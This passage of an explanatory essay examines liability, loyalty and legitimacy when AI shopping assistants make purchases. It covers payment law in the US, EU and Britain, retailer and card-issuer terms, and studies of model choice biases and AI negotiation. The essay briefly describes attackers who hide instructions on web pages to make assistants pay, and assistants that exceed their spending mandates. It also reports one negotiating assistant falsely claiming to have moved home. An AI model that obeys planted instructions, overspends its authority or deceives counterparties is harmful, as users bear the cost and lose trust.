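Liability is harder to determine when someone manipulates the assistant into paying. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. In 2021, the CFPB added in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account details has not furnished access. These rules protect a user who is tricked into giving a criminal their password. But an attacker who hides an instruction on a web page causes the assistant to pay without obtaining the card or the password.

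The case then depends on who initiated the transfer. If the attacker did, the bank should refund the user. The commentary partly supports looking at who caused a transfer, because under it a cash withdrawal is unauthorised when someone forces the consumer to make it. The bank's best reply is that Regulation E generally doesn't protect consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves. A manipulated assistant resembles both a stolen card and a tricked customer, and it is unclear from the text which comparison is right.

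### Credit cards in the United States

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* leaves the question of whether such authority existed to state law. Apparent authority depends on how the cardholder's conduct looks to outsiders, so an assistant's purchase can count as authorised even if the cardholder forbade it.

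In cases of theft, this rule limits the cardholder's liability to $50, and they owe nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the usual limit for debit cards as up to $500, although many issuers protect their customers further.

Under the commentary, the cardholder is again liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority, unless the cardholder has notified the issuer. Goodwin thinks the credit card rule "arguably" covers an assistant that goes beyond its mandate.

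If an attacker manipulates an assistant into making a payment, a credit card user may be better off than a debit card user. Under Regulation Z's commentary, unauthorised use includes a transaction by someone who obtained the card by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". A payment can therefore be unauthorised even if the attacker never obtained the card. The issuer could still deny that the attacker initiated the payment, but the wording favours the user.

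Credit card users may also benefit if the issuer can see a signed mandate. If the mandate sets a $50 limit and the issuer approves an $80 charge, the issuer could hardly claim that the user's conduct made the charge look authorised. Debit users can't make this argument, because the exception in the debit rule depends on who received access, not on how the payment looked. The argument may not work for credit cards either, since under the comment on family members the cardholder is liable regardless of what the issuer knew.

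An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first investigate. The commentary suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and checking where the goods went. These checks would help identify the theft, because the headphones went to a stranger's address. The issuer needs the provider's records to distinguish between the other three events, in which the headphones went to the user's home.

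A cardholder who authorised a payment may still dispute the goods. Goodwin explains that Regulation Z allows disputes over goods that the consumer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If a merchant refuses to resolve a claim, the cardholder can also raise it against the card issuer. But the cardholder may have no claim if the shop delivered exactly what the assistant ordered. Raising a claim against the issuer also generally requires a purchase of more than $50, which would exclude every purchase within the user's limit.

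An issuer that refunds the user may recover the money through a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card networks' rules and takes the money back from the merchant's bank and ultimately from the merchant. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the merchant can contest the chargeback by showing that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated, which is one reason merchants want signed mandates. Goodwin warns merchants that some customers will claim they never accepted goods they simply dislike.

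### Consent to a payment in Europe and Britain

Under European Union payment law, and the British rules derived from it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The payer can consent to a series of payments at once. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. If the payer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that they did, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough.

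No express exception covers a person the user gave access to. A user whose assistant exceeded its mandate can therefore argue more easily than an American debit card user that they never consented. The bank would reply that the user consented to the assistant's payments by registering it, and that the user's private instructions to it don't matter. The same disagreement arises if an attacker manipulated the assistant.

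These protections do not normally cover a misunderstanding, because the user consents to a payment and not to a product. Someone who approves a €49 payment to the headphone seller has authorised it even if they expected a different plug. They must then rely on a claim against the seller or the provider, or on their right to withdraw from the purchase.

Before any bank recovers its money from a merchant, the rules place the loss roughly as follows:

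| Event | US debit card | US credit card | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bank, above a capped amount if the user reports it in time | Issuer | Usually the bank |
| Manipulation | Unclear | Probably the issuer | Unclear |
| Exceeding the mandate | User | Usually the user | Unclear |
| Misunderstanding | User | User, unless they can dispute the goods | User, unless they have another claim or can withdraw |

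### Why an assistant in Britain usually has to stop and ask

UK and EU rules require payment companies to apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The user must supply two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

An assistant that buys headphones while the user is asleep can't supply the user's fingerprint. If it knew the password and controlled the phone, it could pass the bank's check, but the check would no longer show that the user was there. A bank that skips a required check generally can't make the user bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, so it has good reason to insist on the check. This makes fully autonomous purchases difficult in Britain unless an exemption applies.

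The EU exempts small online payments of up to €30 from authentication, though a bank can't keep using the exemption indefinitely without a new check. The €18 detergent could therefore qualify, but not the €49 headphones. Charges that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement need authentication only when the customer sets up the agreement, so an internet company can collect 23 monthly payments of €45 more easily than an assistant can buy one pair of headphones.

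Some providers may avoid cards by using Britain's Open Banking system, which lets regulated firms initiate payments directly from a customer's bank account. Addleshaw Goddard notes that these firms need the customer's explicit consent. Strong customer authentication still applies. If a firm initiates an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and recovers the money from the firm if the firm was responsible.

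Pinsent Masons, another law firm, argues that the authentication rules were designed for payments initiated by people and suit autonomous agents poorly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms in Britain, promised in March 2026 to consider whether the rules need to change, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) confirmed that the government would begin revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can replace them with rules based on outcomes. The consultation said the technical standards had reduced fraud but also added burdensome friction.

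The Treasury also asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agentic payments. Replies are due by 6 October (Linklaters, 2026). Changing only the authentication rules would let assistants buy more without asking the user, but it would remove the approval that now gives the bank its best evidence of consent. The government would then need to say what counts as consent when the user isn't there.

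### Target's terms

Companies are already filling some of these gaps with contracts. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions*, purchases by an AI agent that a customer has expressly authorised to use their account are "considered transactions authorized by you", and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the customer intends. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports that the American retailer changed its terms on 22 March 2026, as it prepared to launch a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini.

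Futurism quotes another clause that makes customers responsible for reviewing the assistant's activity and promptly reporting anything they believe they didn't authorise. Customers can revoke the assistant's access in their account settings, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms.

Between the customer and Target, these terms treat an assistant that exceeds its mandate the same as one that misunderstands it. Read literally, they could also cover purchases made by a manipulated assistant, or even by a thief using the customer's own assistant. But they can't take away the customer's rights against their bank, because federal law doesn't let consumers waive Regulation E's protections by contract.

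The terms are milder in practice than they sound. A Target spokesperson said the company's ordinary returns policy still applies, so a customer can send back a shirt in the wrong size whether they or the assistant chose it. The customer still has to notice the mistake in time and make the return. The same clause would be much harsher if the headphone seller used it, because that seller's sales are final.

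### American Express's protection

On 14 April 2026, by contrast, American Express announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Gebb, an executive at the company, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that existing procedures deal with merchants' errors, but not with cases where neither the merchant nor the cardholder has made one. He said that American Express would back both when the agent was at fault.

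American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The assistant must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- American Express must receive the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a record of what they approved, from the assistant.
- The purchase must deviate from that record.
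- The customer must first start a return with the merchant where possible.

The protection would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting from the error. It may not apply if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" product. The company can change the terms at any time.

The page describes all this as a future service, but Kiplinger says American Express already offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. Anyone relying on that protection should first check that it has started and that it covers their assistant.

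If an assistant orders 100 mugs when the record shows the user approved one, the user would have a clear case for a refund. A refund for the $49 headphones is less certain, because they met the limit and the dispute would be about whether headphones are household goods. The user who said "do not buy" may not have such a claim, because they never approved a purchase and there is no record to compare with the order. American Express plans to let assistants pay only after the user has approved a purchase intent, which should stop that payment. If it went through anyway, the user would need the ordinary dispute process.

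The protection mainly covers purchases that exceed the user's mandate, including many the assistant made through a misunderstanding. It helps most when the user gave exact instructions, so people who delegate shopping to avoid specifying everything would benefit less.

### Card networks' duties and providers' disclaimers

Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers that enable payments by AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. These duties should prevent some mistakes and make others easier to prove, but they don't guarantee that the provider will pay a user who ends up with unwanted headphones. A provider that complies is likely to avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it.

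Providers can try to use their terms of service to prevent claims against them. The Future of Privacy Forum advises them to consider disclaiming responsibility for transactions between users and merchants, but warns that a term placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable. It adds that providers can't use their terms to remove the right, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, to reverse certain errors, though that right may not cover an assistant's own mistakes.

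A disclaimer is easier to defend if it covers something the provider doesn't control, such as a shop failing to ship the goods, than if it covers overspending by an assistant advertised as keeping to a spending limit. In Britain, a company that charges consumers for a service can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. The user would still have to show that the provider had been careless, because even a careful provider's model will sometimes choose the wrong product.

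The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money spent on an unwanted purchase.

### Who should bear the loss

Mastercard asks who should pay for an unwanted pair of blue briefs: the retailer, the developer of the assistant or the customer who delegated the purchase. The card issuer could also bear the loss. A common approach in law and economics places a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so.

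Suppose one purchase in 100 goes wrong and each error costs $30, an average of 30 cents per purchase. An automatic check that catches half the errors saves 15 cents per purchase and costs the provider 2 cents. If the user catches the same half by spending thirty seconds on each order, and values their time at $20 an hour, the check costs about 17 cents. With these invented figures, only the provider's check is worthwhile, but a provider that never pays for errors has less reason to add it. Both checks would be worthwhile if assistants made mistakes as often as in Visa's test, where more than one attempt in five ended in a wrong purchase.

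The *user* chose the assistant, wrote the instruction and saved time by delegating. They may also be the only one who knows which plug their phone needs, so making them pay encourages clearer instructions. But they can't inspect or correct the model, and constant checking would defeat the purpose of delegating. A single household also can't easily absorb a loss such as the $1,036 internet plan.

The *provider* can correct an error for millions of users at once. It earns subscriptions or transaction fees, holds the records and can spread losses over many purchases or insure against them. The main argument against making it pay is that users could present any regretted purchase as a mistake. The provider would pass the cost on to everyone, or protect itself by asking users to confirm every purchase. Limiting its liability to departures from a recorded instruction, as American Express does with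 its protection, would reduce this problem but would not cover users who gave vague instructions.

The *merchant* keeps the profit from the sale and can usually resell a returned product for more than the user could. It can also question an order for 100 mugs from one household. But a merchant that supplied exactly what someone ordered has done nothing wrong, and it may not know that a program placed the order. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift this risk to providers by contract, while smaller ones usually lack the leverage. If merchants had to bear the loss, many would probably block assistants.

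The *issuer* already handles disputes and can spread losses over all its cardholders. It can also recover money from a provider more easily than one customer can. But it ordinarily sees only the merchant and the amount, so it can't prevent most mistakes, and cardholders who never use an assistant would help to pay for them. This objection is weaker when the issuer receives the user's instruction, which is why American Express makes that a condition.

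Who should bear the loss depends on what went wrong. For theft, the present rule works reasonably well, because issuers can detect unusual payments and block cards. When the assistant is manipulated or exceeds its mandate, the provider should usually bear the final loss, since the user can't see a hidden instruction or make the model more reliable. But a user is unlikely to sue over $49, so a right to recover from the provider would be worth little by itself. The issuer should refund the user first and then recover the money from the provider, as banks can from payment initiation firms in Europe.

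When a misunderstanding leads to the wrong purchase, the first remedy should be a return, which often leaves only a small loss. If the goods can't be returned, the provider should pay when a careful shopper would have asked about the missing detail, and the user should pay when only the user knew that it mattered. Since the provider holds the record of the conversation, it should have to produce that record or bear the loss.

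## Whether the assistant acts for the user alone

Suppose an assistant buys headphones for $49 on a day when another shop has the same pair for $42. The purchase was within the user's spending limit and the headphones arrived, so the user has nothing to dispute and will probably never hear of the cheaper pair. The assistant may have searched badly, or it may have favoured a shop that pays the assistant's provider.

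### Loyalty, authority and competence

In agency law, an agent owes the principal loyalty, which means acting only for the principal's benefit in everything the task covers. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal was willing to pay that much.

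An assistant's provider can profit from which products the assistant chooses, even though the assistant itself can't. An assistant is loyal if it chooses products by what suits the user, regardless of what the provider or anyone else would earn from them. A simple test is whether the assistant would have made the same choice if the provider earned the same from every product.

Loyalty differs from authority, which concerns what the user has permitted, and from competence, which concerns how well the assistant does the job:

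| What the assistant does | Authorised | Loyal | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both shops and buys at $42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds both shops and buys at $49 because that shop pays the provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never finds the cheaper shop and buys at $49 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buys at $42 after the user said only to compare | No | Yes | Yes |

An assistant can be disloyal to its user even when its provider gains nothing. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants a phonograph for under $500. The assistant passes over the cheapest seller for one that has promised to help end animal cruelty, because that promise matches values the developer trained into the model. The user therefore pays extra for a cause they didn't choose.

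A loyal assistant can also bargain badly. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer what a buyer would pay from how the assistant describes the buyer, even if it never mentions a figure. For example, an assistant may say it is shopping for a surgeon who loves opera to get a better match, and unintentionally raise the price.

### How a conflict of interest arises

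Commission is the most obvious source of conflict. If both headphone shops paid the provider 4%, the fee merchants reportedly paid for Instant Checkout, the provider would earn $1.96 on the $49 pair and $1.68 on the $42 pair. Having the assistant choose the $49 pair would earn the provider an extra 28 cents and cost the user an extra $7. The incentive is much stronger if only the more expensive shop pays. Any fee per purchase also gives the provider a reason to have the assistant buy something when the best advice would be to buy nothing.

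Sponsored placement works similarly, except that the seller pays for a prominent position rather than for a sale. Either the shop or the provider can sell these positions.

Some assistant providers are also retailers. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) discuss Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs its own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations. They show that Amazon has a motive to steer its customers, but not that it does so.

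A restricted list of merchants can also hide the $42 pair. This may be nobody's fault, since a provider can't make every shop admit its assistant. But the provider has a conflict of interest if it charges shops for a place on the list. Users who don't know about the list may think the assistant has searched the whole market.

A provider can steer an assistant with a few sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users normally don't see. Riedl and Desai point out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers the company's own. That is acceptable in a shop's own chatbot, where customers know it works for the shop, but the same instruction would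 make a shopper's personal assistant work for someone other than the shopper.

### What models favour without instructions

Models also favour some products for reasons that have little to do with the user, even when no provider has told them to. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to measure these preferences. Its results page showed two rows of four products from Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. A model saw a picture of the page and had to choose one product that would suit a typical person.

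The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They shuffled the positions, altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's endorsement) or "Only X Remaining". They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews and a constant for the product itself. The probability that the model chooses product j is

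P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

The table shows what would happen to a product that a model otherwise chose 10% of the time. The figures in the top row are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
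| Move from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Move to top row with "Sponsored" tag | 25% | 20% | 11% |

An advertiser usually pays for a better position, and the sponsored tag comes with it. All three models counted the tag against a product, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 the better position far outweighed it, so this penalty may not protect the user.

For those two models, a place in the top row had about the same effect as halving the price. Column preferences also differed between models, with GPT-4.1 favouring the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth.

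A preference for the top row isn't disloyal in itself, because nobody paid the models to have it, and human shoppers favour the top of a page too. But whoever arranges the page can charge advertisers more for the top row because the models prefer it. If the assistant's provider arranges the page or takes a share of the advertising money, it profits from a flaw in its own assistant and has less reason to fix it.

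Sellers can exploit the models' preferences without paying for a position. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the assistant, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials with each description. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no reliable difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A rewrite can help the user if it makes a real advantage clearer, but not if it only uses wording that the model tends to favor.

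Changing the model can shift sales between products even if the shop changes nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's selections went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A user may therefore get a different product from the same request after the assistant is updated.

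Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced their preference for certain positions, which remained when they received a plain list of product data without a picture. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the shop's endorsement. The models almost always kept to a stated budget, colour or brand, so their own preferences can affect the choice most when the user specifies little.

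These models are now more than a year old. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions on a later poster with the same title, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that assistants were "strongly biased choosers". But the mock shop had no product pages to open, and an assistant that can open them may depend less on where a listing appears.

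### Project Deal

When assistants bargain, a user can lose money because the other side has a better model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in December 2025. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in real belongings for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how their assistant should negotiate. The company turned the answers into instructions for each person's assistant.

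The assistants then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system. Nobody approved the deals or could step in during the bargaining. A footnote states that Anthropic does not think such systems should be deployed this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned which copy was real only after completing a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

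Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

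The price estimates cover only completed sales, and the assistants were not paired at random. If Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its bargaining skill.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages can hide unfair deals, because one that is unfair to the buyer can cancel out one that is unfair to the seller. Participants' rankings of the four markets don't have this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. These people had seen their results from all four markets side by side, whereas an ordinary user sees only one result and has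 even less chance of noticing a bad one.

Instructions to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. A user with a weaker model may therefore not be able to make up for it by telling the assistant to bargain hard.

One participant's assistant bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste, but had not learned from a short interview that he already had that snowboard. Another assistant, while arranging for two colleagues to share a day with a dog, claimed to have just moved into a new home.

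The sample was small, and the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were unusually willing to let AI act for them. They traded with colleagues, using money the company had given them. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger model, so the finding that this model gets better prices suits the company, though the finding that customers can't tell is less convenient for it.

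Project Deal mainly measured competence, since nobody told Haiku to favour the other side. But competence also raises a question of loyalty when the provider chooses the user's model. A provider that quietly moves a user's negotiations to a cheaper model to save computing costs puts its own interests first, even if the model negotiates as well as it can. Anthropic also supplied the assistants on both sides of every deal. A human agent who represents both buyer and seller normally needs consent from both, and a provider that took a commission on each sale would want the deal to close at almost any price.

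### What British consumer law requires

One risk the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identifies in *Agentic AI and consumers* is that an assistant may not be a "faithful servant". A provider could steer people towards products that earn it more but suit them less, and detailed personalisation could make the steering harder to notice. According to the paper, an AI agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break existing law. A provider that sent its users to the $49 shop for a commission would therefore already risk breaking the law in Britain.

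The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published the same day, tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. One of its examples is a service that asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should clearly disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding but indicates how the CMA expects businesses to comply.

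Disclosure works well for a comparison service, because a customer who learns that it covers only six suppliers can look elsewhere before buying. An assistant authorised to spend up to a limit may complete the purchase before the user reads anything. A provider could explain its commissions when the user sets up the mandate, but a user who reads "we may earn money from some sellers" can't tell whether the provider will earn a commission on a particular pair of headphones. It would be more useful to require the assistant to ask the user before buying from a seller that pays the provider if it has found the same product for less elsewhere.

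### The proposal for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because users often can't see which options the assistant rejected or why. They want American law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop the models and those that offer assistants to the public, since nobody can sue the software itself. The duty would apply only while an assistant was acting with a user's delegated authority, and would have four parts:

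- The company discloses commercial relationships that could influence the assistant, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- It does not steer users towards its own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests.
- It uses data from the assistant's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- It obtains the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

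The rule on data would apply even when the user lost nothing. A company that studied its users' purchases to plan its own product range would need their consent, just as a lawyer may not use a client's secrets to trade shares.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think the duty needs new legislation. They argue that courts are unlikely to derive it from existing agency law, because that law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. The June draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would have gone some way towards such a duty by forbidding providers to benefit themselves to the user's detriment. The Stanford proposal would start with sectors that are already regulated, such as health care and finance, so an assistant that buys headphones might not be covered for years.

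Riedl and Desai prefer to start with industry practice, and would have developers train models to be loyal, as they now train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that courts treat companies better when they have acted before the law required it, and cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and won when the jeweller Tiffany sued it. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because eBay had its own reasons to remove counterfeits, which damage a marketplace's reputation, while a provider that gives up commissions loses revenue its customers would never have noticed.

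If the user says only "find me some good headphones", it is hard to say what loyalty requires. Riedl and Desai see this as a strength of the duty of loyalty, which exists partly because a principal can't spell out every wish. But a duty to find the best product would be unworkable when the user hasn't said whether they care more about price, sound or comfort. In the mock shop, three models given the same vague request often chose different products, and nobody could say which was right. The duty should therefore govern the reasons for a choice more than its result. The assistant may choose any pair that a sensible shopper might, but the provider's earnings must not influence the choice. The assistant should ask about any important preference the user hasn't stated.

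Commissions can pay for assistants that cost users nothing, as Meta hopes they will for Muse. If the law banned them, providers would probably charge subscriptions, and people who couldn't afford one would lose the service or get a weaker model. Companies also have duties to their shareholders, but Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that health care and finance already balance such duties with those owed to patients and clients. Their proposal also does not ban commissions. A provider could charge every seller the same flat fee, say $1 a sale. It would then have no reason to prefer the $49 pair to the $42 one, though it would still earn money only if the user bought something.

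Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see this kind of steering and that each loses too little to sue over. They therefore want regulators as well as courts to police it, and would require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Incident reports would catch an assistant that books an expensive partner hotel against instructions. They would probably miss one that costs a million users $7 each, because no single purchase would look like an incident.

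Regulators could detect such steering through experiments like the mock shop. An auditor with access to the provider's system could give the assistant the same shopping task many times, attaching the commission to a randomly chosen seller each time. If the assistant chose a seller more often when that seller paid, the commission must have influenced it. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12% in how often the assistant chose a seller, the auditor would need about 3,800 trials with the commission and 3,800 without. Unlike a human buyer, a program can repeat a task thousands of times without detecting the audit, provided the test looks like ordinary use.

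Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish the results of such tests, showing how each model responds to position, tags, price and ratings. Users and regulators could then compare assistants before trusting them with money. The tests would have to cover the finished assistant as well as the model, because the provider's hidden instructions could change the assistant's choices. Evaluators would also have to repeat the tests after every update, since one update to Gemini reversed its preference for a row.

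## When a valid contract is still not legitimate

A user may have a fair complaint even if the assistant searched honestly, kept to its spending limit and accepted a contract that a court would enforce. Suppose the internet company prints the full terms of its 24-month plan in large type beside the $1 offer. The assistant compares every plan in the area, finds this one is the cheapest and pays the $1. The user learns about the contract when the first $45 charge arrives.

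The purchase is technically correct, because the software followed its instructions and limits. It is probably also valid, since the company disclosed the terms prominently and courts judge agreement by outward conduct. But a commitment is legitimate if the person bound by it has good reason to accept it as binding, apart from its being correct or valid. This user has hardly any such reason, because they allowed purchases of up to $50 and this one costs $1,036.

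Correctness, validity and legitimacy can also combine in other ways:

| Purchase | Correct | Valid | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent at an ordinary price from the usual shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet plan with its terms in large type | Yes | Probably | No |
| Detergent for $18, when the user asked for the lowest price and another shop charged $16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detergent the user picked in person, on an English website whose order button didn't mention payment | Yes | No | Yes |

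The $18 detergent is a poor choice, but anyone who delegates shopping accepts some poor choices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a formal theory of delegated AI, similarly treats a bad choice within an agent's authority as a measurable loss and anything outside that authority as a violation. In the English case, the law releases the buyer because of the button, but a buyer who saw the price and wanted the detergent has no good reason to keep it without paying.

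The law has to let sellers rely on what they can see, so it will enforce some contracts that the buyer never had good reason to accept. A sceptic might say that calling these contracts illegitimate only expresses regret, and that the user should pay unless a contract is bad enough for the law to refuse to enforce it. But knowing which contracts they are helps a provider decide whom to refund and a legislature decide which rules to change.

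### What writers on AI mean by legitimacy

Writing on AI has no settled definition of "civic legitimacy", a phrase that might seem to name this gap. *Delegated Intelligence*, an essay on Substack, claims that AI agents do not understand "the difference between legal compliance and civic legitimacy", but never defines the second term. Its next sentence contrasts procedurally correct decisions with substantively fair ones, so fairness is probably part of the meaning. The essay is mostly about companies and public agencies whose AI systems decide on other people's loans, claims or benefits. *Guidance for the Emerging Field of Civic A.I*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses legitimacy in a related sense to discuss the conditions under which AI systems may operate near democratic judgment, which has little to do with an assistant making purchases for its user.

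"Legitimacy" has several meanings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological one, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. A 2025 article from Transforming Society gives three conditions for the legitimate use of power, namely equality before the law, the consent of the governed and sufficient justification. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), all of an AI system's legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it.

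Widespread belief can't settle whether one purchase should bind one user. People may go along with a bad contract because they never noticed it, or reject a good purchase because they no longer like the colour. But Abiri's main distinction, between how well a system performs and what gives it the right to decide, still applies. The assistant that found the cheapest internet plan performed well, but that didn't by itself give it the right to decide.

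### Four conditions

Without a settled definition, four conditions can serve as a test of whether a user has good reason to accept a commitment:

1. The authorisation covered this kind of commitment.
2. Someone on the user's side could have known the terms in time to refuse them.
3. The user can contest the purchase and undo it.
4. An identifiable person or company answers for it.

Work on power over the public sets similar conditions. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that powerful institutions should make significant decisions by clear, defensible and publicly accessible rules, and that opaque computer systems undermine this. *Delegated Intelligence* lists revocability and contestability among its principles. A buyer has less at stake than a citizen facing the state, but has the same reasons to want to know the rules and be able to object.

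The condition about undoing a purchase is too strict, because people legitimately buy non-refundable concert tickets knowing that the sale is final. So the user must be able to contest every purchase, but may give up the right to undo one if they do so knowingly.

A purchase involves so many companies that it is easy to overlook the need for someone to answer for it. Suppose the shop refers a complaint to the provider, the provider says it only supplies software, and the bank says the payment was authorised. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls arrangements in which nobody is accountable "ethics sinks", and argues that they result from design decisions rather than anything inherent in AI. By contrast, Desai and Riedl mention a company head whose software made pricing errors. He honoured the prices it had quoted to customers and kept testing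 it to prevent more errors.

### Binding oneself in advance

One defence of the assistant's purchases is that the user agreed to them before they happened:

1. People may bind themselves in advance to a class of acts and leave the choice among them to others.
2. The user did this by letting the assistant buy household goods and services for up to $50.
3. This purchase belongs to that class.
4. So it binds the user legitimately.

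People can bind themselves to choices they leave to someone else. A diner who orders the chef's menu owes the price even if they dislike the fish, and someone who sends a friend to bid at an auction has to pay for what the friend wins. Kang (2025), in *Agentic AI systems and algorithmic accountability*, imagines a user who tells an assistant to buy a concert ticket once the price drops below $100. The user hasn't chosen the seller or the moment, but gets what they described.

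The household mandate describes much less. It is mostly a sum, which limits how much the assistant can spend but barely limits what it can buy, though the user probably had soap and light bulbs in mind. American constitutional law has a similar problem when Congress gives power to a government agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains that Congress can't simply grant an agency authority and must also supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A mandate to spend "up to $50" looks like a grant of authority without such a principle.

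The comparison helps the user less than it first appears to. Courts have rarely struck down a law for lacking such a principle. Congress also gives away power over other people, while the user risks only their own money, which they are entitled to be careless with. But a provider shouldn't assume that a user who typed a number meant to be careless.

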